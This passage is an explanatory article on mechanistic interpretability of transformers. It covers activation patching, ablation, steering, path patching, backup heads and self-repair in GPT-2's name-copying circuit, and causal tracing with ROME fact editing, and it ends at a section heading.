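# Editing a transformer's activations and tracing what happens in the layers between

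## What an activation edit can show, and what it leaves open

A large language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. To do this, it computes many vectors, or long lists of numbers, called activations. These depend on the input text, unlike the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. An activation edit is any change to the activations while the model runs, with the weights left unchanged. The researcher then compares the output with that of an unedited run.

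These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network's inner parts produce its behaviour. A model's vectors may track whether a text is in French, for example, without that information affecting the prediction. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes the usual point that observation can show that an internal quantity tracks a property, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it.

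So an edit that changes the output is real evidence, but it doesn't show which later components carried the change or what they computed along the way. Both are hard to determine, for reasons related to the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Every layer then reads from this vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

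Each layer has two sublayers, attention and then an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does this to the stream x:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads move information between token positions, and each does two separable jobs. The query-key part compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones and gives each a weight. The output-value part determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. For example, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", which GPT-2 continues with "athan" with high probability. In the simplest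 account, the query-key part of one head picks out the token that followed the earlier "N", and the output-value part copies that token into the prediction.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. ReLU, the simplest such function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

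Before each sublayer, and once more before the output, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. The older method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while models such as Llama 2 only divide by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). This matters for edits because a large added vector raises the divisor and so shrinks everything else in the stream. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that patching a single component of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, barely changed the final divisor. They warn that zeroing components in the last few layers might change it more.

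At the end, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum as long as the normalization divisor stays fixed, with a direct contribution from every head and every MLP layer.

The usual measure of an edit is the logit difference, for example the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, an edit that simply damages the model may also improve the logit difference by lowering the score of the wrong answer.

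### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activation at one layer and one position, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of the model's own. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved activation was enough to produce that shift in the Colosseum run.

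The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that using a source prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that store the language. If a later component needs two inputs at once, supplying only one will leave the output unchanged, even though the component needs that input. *PatchLens* is therefore too quick to take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere.

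Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero or the output's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. In most situations they recommend patching over both kinds of ablation. Patching changes one thing while holding the rest steady, and it tends to keep the model closer to states it would reach by itself.

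Steering adds the same vector to the residual stream for every prompt, to push the model towards some behaviour. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation on one set of prompts and subtract the average on a contrasting set. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists many other methods, including ones for making vectors for writing style, persona and refusing requests.

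One expression covers all of these. Let h be the vector at the edited place and v the change to it. In patching, v is the other run's vector minus h. In zero ablation of a component, v is minus that component's output. In steering, the researcher picks v in advance. The total effect of the edit is then

f(h + v) − f(h)

where f is everything after the edited layer, up to the logits or the logit difference. The rest of the prompt also enters into f, because later attention heads draw on other token positions. "Total" means that the quantity lumps together every way in which the change can reach the output.

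Researchers use freezing to separate the paths through which an edit has its effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) defines freezing as a special case of patching, in which the researcher edits an earlier activation and resets a later one to the value it had in the unedited run. The edit can no longer act through the reset activation, so any remaining effect must come through another path.

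### Why the later layers are opaque

A researcher with access to the weights can compute f for any h and v and inspect every intermediate number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, the low-level causal facts about a network are already known. Researchers still lack a description short enough for a person to follow. Even for transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that writing out how one head's output-value part links every token to every other takes a table of about 2.5 billion entries.

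The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) counted them for image classifiers that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running total. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2^n paths. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with two sublayers each. Counting each sublayer as a block gives 2^24 paths, or about 16.8 million, at a single token position.

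Counting the attention heads separately greatly increases the number of paths. Each attention sublayer then has 13 options, its 12 heads or the skip, and each MLP has two. That makes 26 combinations per layer and 26^12, or about 10^17, across all 12 layers. An edit halfway through the model still leaves about 309 million paths through the remaining six layers. These figures exclude paths through other token positions.

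Most of those paths may contribute very little. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. They ran some of the model's 144 attention heads on the real prompt and the rest on a prompt with a different number. Running two heads on the real prompt recovered 72.8% of the model's performance, by their loss-based measure, and running eight recovered 98.0%. The test covered one narrow behaviour, and only heads, not MLP layers. The researchers also caution that such a result shows that a set of paths is sufficient, not that it is complete. For example, if a majority vote among identical components determines the output, any majority will look like the whole mechanism.

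Even if only a few paths were important, the problem would not be easy, because paths interact. If every component were linear, the paths' contributions would add up and one could measure each separately. Elhage and colleagues achieve this in their models without MLPs by recording the attention weights in one run and reusing them in a second, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

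MLP neurons can make it impossible to attribute an effect to individual paths. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b arrive by separate paths and both start at 0. Raising either one to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 1 makes the output 1. There is no good way to assign that output to one path or the other.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give the general form by expanding a residual network into a series. The series starts with the input z, followed by one term for each block F_i and then terms for pairs of blocks, of the form F′_j(z)F_i(z), where F′_j is the derivative of the later block. So the strength of a path through two blocks depends on the derivative of the later block, and that derivative changes with the input. Longer paths bring in higher derivatives, which Dherin and Munn describe as significantly harder to interpret.

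### Two networks that agree until someone looks inside

In a toy example, network A takes a number x and outputs 2x. Network B outputs x + ReLU(x), using a direct connection from input to output and one neuron in parallel. If x rises from 1 to 2, both outputs rise from 2 to 4. An experiment that only feeds in positive numbers and records the output can't distinguish the two networks, because ReLU(x) equals x for every positive x.

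If we freeze B's neuron at 1, its value before the edit, and raise x to 2 again, the output is 2 + 1 = 3. The edit now adds 1 instead of 2, so half of the original change went through the neuron. Network A has no neuron to freeze. Setting x to −1 also distinguishes the networks, because A then outputs −2 and B outputs −1.

Freezing the unit and making the edit to −1 establish different things. A network C could have the same layout as B, except that its one unit passes x along unchanged. Freezing that unit at 1 gives 3, just as in B. This shows that the unit lies on the route, but not whether it blocks negative numbers or copies everything. The edit to −1 distinguishes these two cases. If x is always positive in ordinary use, however, −1 is an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the network would not reach without the edit. The difference between B and C is then real but doesn't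 affect what either network does in practice.

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix that describes how a very small change in one vector changes a later vector. In network B, where both vectors are single numbers, it is the slope. At x = 1 the slope is 2, with 1 coming from the direct connection and 1 from the neuron. Extrapolating from x = 1 with that slope predicts an output of −2 at x = −1, but the true output is −1. For a very small edit v, J times v is a good estimate of the edit's total effect. The estimate may be poor for a large edit, because the edit can switch neurons on or off along the way.

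### Effect, route and computation

There are three questions to ask about any activation edit: whether it changes the output (effect), which components the change travels through (route), and what those components compute (computation). An answer that settles one of these questions is often inadequate for the next.

Comparing the edited run with the unedited one gives evidence of an effect. *The Weight of Silence* argues that a single type of edit gives only weak evidence, because the result may come from side effects of that edit. For example, GPT-2 small normally continues "The organization estimates that [N]-" with a number 88.1% of the time. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fed all the heads a version of the prompt blurred with random noise, the rate fell to 26.9%. When they fed the heads a prompt with a different number, the rate stayed at 88.1%, though different numbers became more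 likely. The noise result suggests that the heads are needed to produce a number at all, but the swap result does not, because the swapped prompt still contains a number and the blurred one may not.

To learn which route an edit's effect takes through the model, the researcher has to intervene a second time, further along. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two layouts that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching either component changes the output in both layouts. To distinguish them, the researcher has to patch the single connection from A to the output, a method known as path patching.

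Such gaps between direct and total effect occur in large models. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla picks the right letter when answering multiple-choice questions. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) together made up 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter's logit. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain. By contrast, one head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly because it supplied information to later heads, which then picked out the letter.

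The third question is what the components on the route do, described precisely enough to predict their behaviour on inputs not used to form the description. Results tend to be weakest here. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that finding which parts matter "does not consider what computations they perform". The Chinchilla team proposed that the letter-picking heads look for the "Nth item in an enumeration". This account held up fairly well on ordinary questions with the labels A to D, but when the team replaced the labels with random letters, it explained only part of what the heads did.

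Steering raises a similar question, since a steered model may give the right answer by an unusual process. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on one Qwen and one Llama model, with a selected task for each. They compared each edit with the gain in the target answer's margin from patching natural activations into all the remaining layers. Patching the natural activation into only one layer produced less than 2% of that gain. Steering at the same layer produced 54% of it in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but only with vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. Steering clearly had an effect, but that effect is poor evidence about how either model does the task without steering, because vectors that long probably put the later layers in a state that doesn't otherwise occur.

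### Features and transcoders

Describing what a component computes requires units that a person can recognise, and neurons are often poor units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A feature here is a direction in activation space that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Researchers usually find features by training a dictionary, a second, much wider network that reconstructs the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list.

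A transcoder is a dictionary that imitates a whole MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues define it in two steps, where x is the input to the MLP:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP's output, with a penalty on large activations that drives most entries of z to zero. Some versions, called cross-layer transcoders, also predict contributions to the outputs of later MLP layers.

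Transcoders are appealing because the direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same token is the early feature's activation times a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. Unlike the results of patching or a Jacobian, that number is the same for every input. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do.

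But a transcoder may resemble the MLP it replaces only in its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features were near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these copies made up between 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations, and the share was larger in the largest model than in the smallest. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, which means they helped reproduce the layer's output but did not respond as the layer does to small changes in its input. Because an edit changes the input to every later layer, a path traced through such features needs to be checked with further edits to the original model.

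## GPT-2's name-copying circuit: heads that matter only when others fail

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small handles one small piece of grammar to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers still use this circuit to test circuit-finding methods. The paper was also an early warning that ablation can mislead, because the model performed almost as well after the researchers removed the heads that seemed to contribute most to the behaviour.

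### The task and the 26 heads

In the indirect object identification task, the model has to complete a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the repeated name, and the correct name's logit was higher in 99.3% of cases.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names. No name repeats in these prompts, so there is no right answer, but the grammar stays the same. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

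| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Pass on similar information by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
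| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect on the answer. The researchers developed path patching to find out which heads feed which others. In a test of whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) affects where name mover 9.9 attends, for example, head 8.6 is the sender and the query vector of head 9.9 is the receiver.

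1. Run the original prompt and the three-name prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the three-name prompt. Freeze every other attention head at its original value.
3. In this run, compute what the receiver's value would be, and save it.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the saved value at the receiver. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

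A large drop means the connection is important. Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks any route through them, but the MLP layers still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" path between two heads may run through several MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues used a stricter version in Chinchilla. Since a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, they subtracted the sender's original output from the receiver's input and added the sender's output from the other prompt, which leaves everything between the two components unchanged.

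Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that had a large positive effect by the direct path. On average, these name movers gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To test whether the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers multiplied the vectors for various names by each head's output-value matrix. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

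One step further back, four S-inhibition heads fed the name movers' queries. Patching those connections moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. To separate them, the researchers patched in outputs from prompts where one or both signals were wrong. Let p be 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed. Let t be 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. The logit difference was then roughly

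2.31p + 0.99t

With both signals reversed it fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model chose "John" about as firmly as it had chosen "Mary".

This is unusually good evidence about a computation. It also led to the prediction that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the share of prompts on which "John" scored higher than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%.

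The researchers didn't work out how the heads encode position. They also left out the MLPs, so the circuit they mapped includes only attention heads. The model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP after the first, but it failed completely when they removed all of them.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had found several heads for each role, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check for any they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads now had large direct effects on the answer. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", using a somewhat arbitrary 2% threshold. Only four behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Both negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less after the ablation, and one began to promote it.

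A one-neuron example shows why ablation misses this. Let a be the output of the main component, and let a backup neuron compute ReLU(1 − a):

Y = a + ReLU(1 − a)

In the ordinary run, a is 1, the backup gives 0, and Y is 1. If we set a to 0, the backup gives 1 and Y is still 1, so a appears to do nothing. But if we freeze the backup at 0 and then set a to 0, Y falls to 0, because a was supplying the entire output. A Jacobian doesn't show this contribution either, because anywhere between 0 and 1 the slope is 1 through the direct connection and −1 through the backup, and the two cancel out.

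In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent experiment in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their ordinary outputs then lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups account for part of the repair. Unlike the neuron in the example, they also contributed before the ablation.

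### Faithfulness and completeness

Backup heads make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. Researchers usually check faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The 26-head circuit did well on this test, keeping 87% of the model's performance as the logit difference fell by 0.46. However, a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads lost only 0.1, so researchers who relied on faithfulness alone would choose the smaller circuit and miss the backup heads.

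Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness. A complete circuit should still match the model after any set of its heads is removed from both. If two identical circuits work in parallel and either is enough, an account containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that circuit leaves the account with nothing while the model still works. The 26 heads passed when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

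### Self-repair in other models

Wang's team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

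The researchers compared each layer's total effect with its direct effect, measured with everything else frozen. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller, even though damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed.

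Ablating a whole layer removes a lot at once, and factual prompts are a narrow test. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports ablations of single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small open model. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

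Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of the repair came from the final normalisation step (LayerNorm). Ablating a head often lowers the number LayerNorm divides by, so every other contribution to the answer grows. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. At least some self-repair is therefore a side effect of the edit, and how often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it was most useful, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when the researchers replaced the head's output with output from other text, and every time when they replaced it with zero.

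However, LayerNorm explains little of why GPT-2's backup heads become more important. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's divisors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of that increase.

### Does anything switch on?

A model can partly compensate for a removed component even when no idle backup takes over its work. Rushing and Nanda call one way this can happen anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

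Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already present. They turned a signal down in steps and then reversed it, instead of deleting it. A component that switches on in response should stay flat until some threshold and then rise. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 neurons and other directions tested followed a straight line instead, and 52 of those 68 moved against the signal. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven moved against the signal.

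The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that every compensating component opposed the signal before the ablation. A component that computes ReLU(1 − a) would also give a straight line as a falls from 1 to 0, yet it contributes nothing in the ordinary run, when a = 1. Rushing and Nanda also saw GPT-2's backup heads moving names on ordinary text without any ablation, which neither explanation fully accounts for. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that earlier heads have usually done it before the later ones run.

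It is also unclear what the backup heads respond to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backups in Pythia-410M responded gradually as researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one.

 

The same experiments in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also tested whether the backups respond directly to the retrieval heads. Cutting only the direct connections between them did not produce the response, so the backups must respond at least partly to something that other components pass along.

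In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been edited. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this doesn't explain its backup heads. But it is another reason to expect later layers in newer models to respond to an edit.

### Noising, denoising and the interaction term

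Self-repair is one case of the more general problem that a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues worked out what this means for activation patching.

Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising runs the clean prompt and gives one component its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as the three-name version. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean activation. Let M be the component's clean output and B everything that bypasses it through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. M′ and B′ are their values on the corrupted prompt. With Y as the logit difference, the quantities are:

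NIE = Y(M, B) − Y(M′, B)

PIE = Y(M, B′) − Y(M′, B′)

INT = Y(M, B) − Y(M′, B) − Y(M, B′) + Y(M′, B′)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). The interaction (INT) is NIE − PIE. An effect is "indirect" if the change of prompt acts through M, even if M writes straight to the logits. The pure direct effect, Y(M′, B) − Y(M′, B′), is the effect that bypasses M. The total effect of changing the prompt is the sum of the pure direct effect, PIE and INT.

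Two small functions show how far apart the measures can be. M and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Function | Y(1, 1) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 0) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(M + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, M + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first function is the neuron from the previous section, which needs both inputs. Removing M destroys the output, but restoring M alone recovers none of it. The second function needs only one of its inputs, as with a backup. Removing M has no effect, but restoring it recovers the whole output. A researcher who only used noising would call M essential in the first case and irrelevant in the second, and one who only used denoising would conclude the opposite.

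For smooth functions, the size of the interaction depends on curvature:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M = M − M′ and δ_B = B − B′ are the changes in the component and its bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Y, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. NIE and PIE both measure the effect of changing M, one with the bypass clean and the other with it corrupted. They differ only if changing B alters the slope of Y with respect to M, and a second derivative measures that change in slope. For example, if Y = 3MB, that derivative is 3, so moving M from 0 to 2 and B from 0 to 1 gives an INT of 6.

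So the interaction is small when the two prompts are nearly alike, and zero when the later layers just add the two changes together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by comparing the rankings of attention heads by NIE and by PIE. They ran every patch in full instead of using attribution patching, a faster estimate from gradients. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. On the name task with three-name prompts, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919. Whether the direction of patching makes any difference can therefore depend on the choice of prompts.

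### The circuit re-examined

Here are the averages over 1,000 prompt pairs for some of the heads in the original circuit, in logits and rounded:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
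| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 ranks first among all 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising, which even makes name mover 9.6 look harmful. Denoising, however, nearly misses the induction head, which helps to detect a repeated name. When that head alone is restored in a prompt with three different names, there is no repeated name to detect. Averages also hide differences between prompts, since PIE varied by more than its own average for 22 of the 26 heads.

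If a head stands in for the name movers, its NIE should rise once they are gone, but for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, it barely changed. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, with its NIE rising from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Gong and colleagues froze all eight heads together, so their result is compatible with a few of the eight doing most of the repair.

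Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all 144 ablated on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the difference by 1.08.

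This affects faithfulness scores, because faithfulness is the effect of noising everything outside the circuit as a group. A group's effect is the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every trio and so on. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million interaction terms, so measuring each head separately can't predict the total effect.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on toy transformers whose circuits they already know, but the problem is mostly absent from these models. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. Each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of changing different components rarely interact. In 99 of 129 of these programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. A method could therefore do very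 well on these models and still misrank GPT-2's heads.

### Using the interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the interaction and treating it as information. A value near zero means that the direction of patching hardly matters for that component and those prompts. A large negative value suggests that other components make this one less necessary, and a large positive value suggests that its effect depends on them. They don't reject patching or recommend replacing NIE with PIE, which would lose the induction and duplicate-token heads.

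That seems right, and INT takes little extra compute, needing only one more patched run per component than noising alone. But the sign only hints at a component's role. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, for quite different reasons. INT also doesn't show which other component is involved. Three backup heads with negative values did not depend on the name movers, while head 11.2, which clearly does, had a value of almost zero.

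Finding such dependencies still requires removing components in combination. Gong and colleagues offer a shortcut when the main components are already known. They remove those first, then look for heads whose ablation now has a larger effect. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they first removed other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. It worked less well elsewhere. In twelve tests on several mechanisms, its scores agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

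## Facts in GPT models: where restoring an activation works and where editing works

GPT-2 small can solve the name task using names already in the prompt, but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to supply "Seattle" from its weights. Two studies, from 2022 and 2023, reached conclusions that seem to conflict about whether researchers can find where a model stores such a fact and use that location to change it. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in these studies, which had 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. But the studies exposed a mistake that is easy to make with any model, that of assuming the place where restoring an activation works is also the place to edit.

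### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of patching called causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 factual statements. Each test takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the vectors' usual spread, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
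3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one token and one layer. Let everything after it respond normally.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer in run 3 minus its probability in run 2. Restoring an activation is a form of denoising, so it can miss components that need two inputs at once.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, almost half. This strong effect in the middle layers, several words before the prediction, was new. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also worked, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

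Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention sublayers separately. On the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention was more important at the end of the prompt.

A restored residual stream contains everything the earlier layers wrote at that token, so the result for layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 computed anything. In a further test, the researchers restored the stream as before but froze that token's MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention sublayers instead did not cause this drop at the lowest layers. The early activations therefore seem to identify the subject in a form that later MLPs still have to process, with that processing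 mostly complete by the higher layers.

Meng and colleagues inferred from this that the middle MLP layers store facts. In their account, these layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about that subject. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) tests this account by changing the weights. It treats W, the second matrix of an MLP, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the last subject token are the key k, and the MLP's output Wk is the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the Space Needle and a value v\* that leads to "Paris".

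The key is an average over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. To find the value, an optimiser searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common and keeps the disturbance to other facts small. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, any key at right angles to k\* still gives its old output.

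In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of cases on the original prompt and in 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that Curie worked with "the physician Joseph Lister", but its description of the physicist Robert Millikan's field stayed the same.

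Edits also generalised best when made at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the causal tracing results as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

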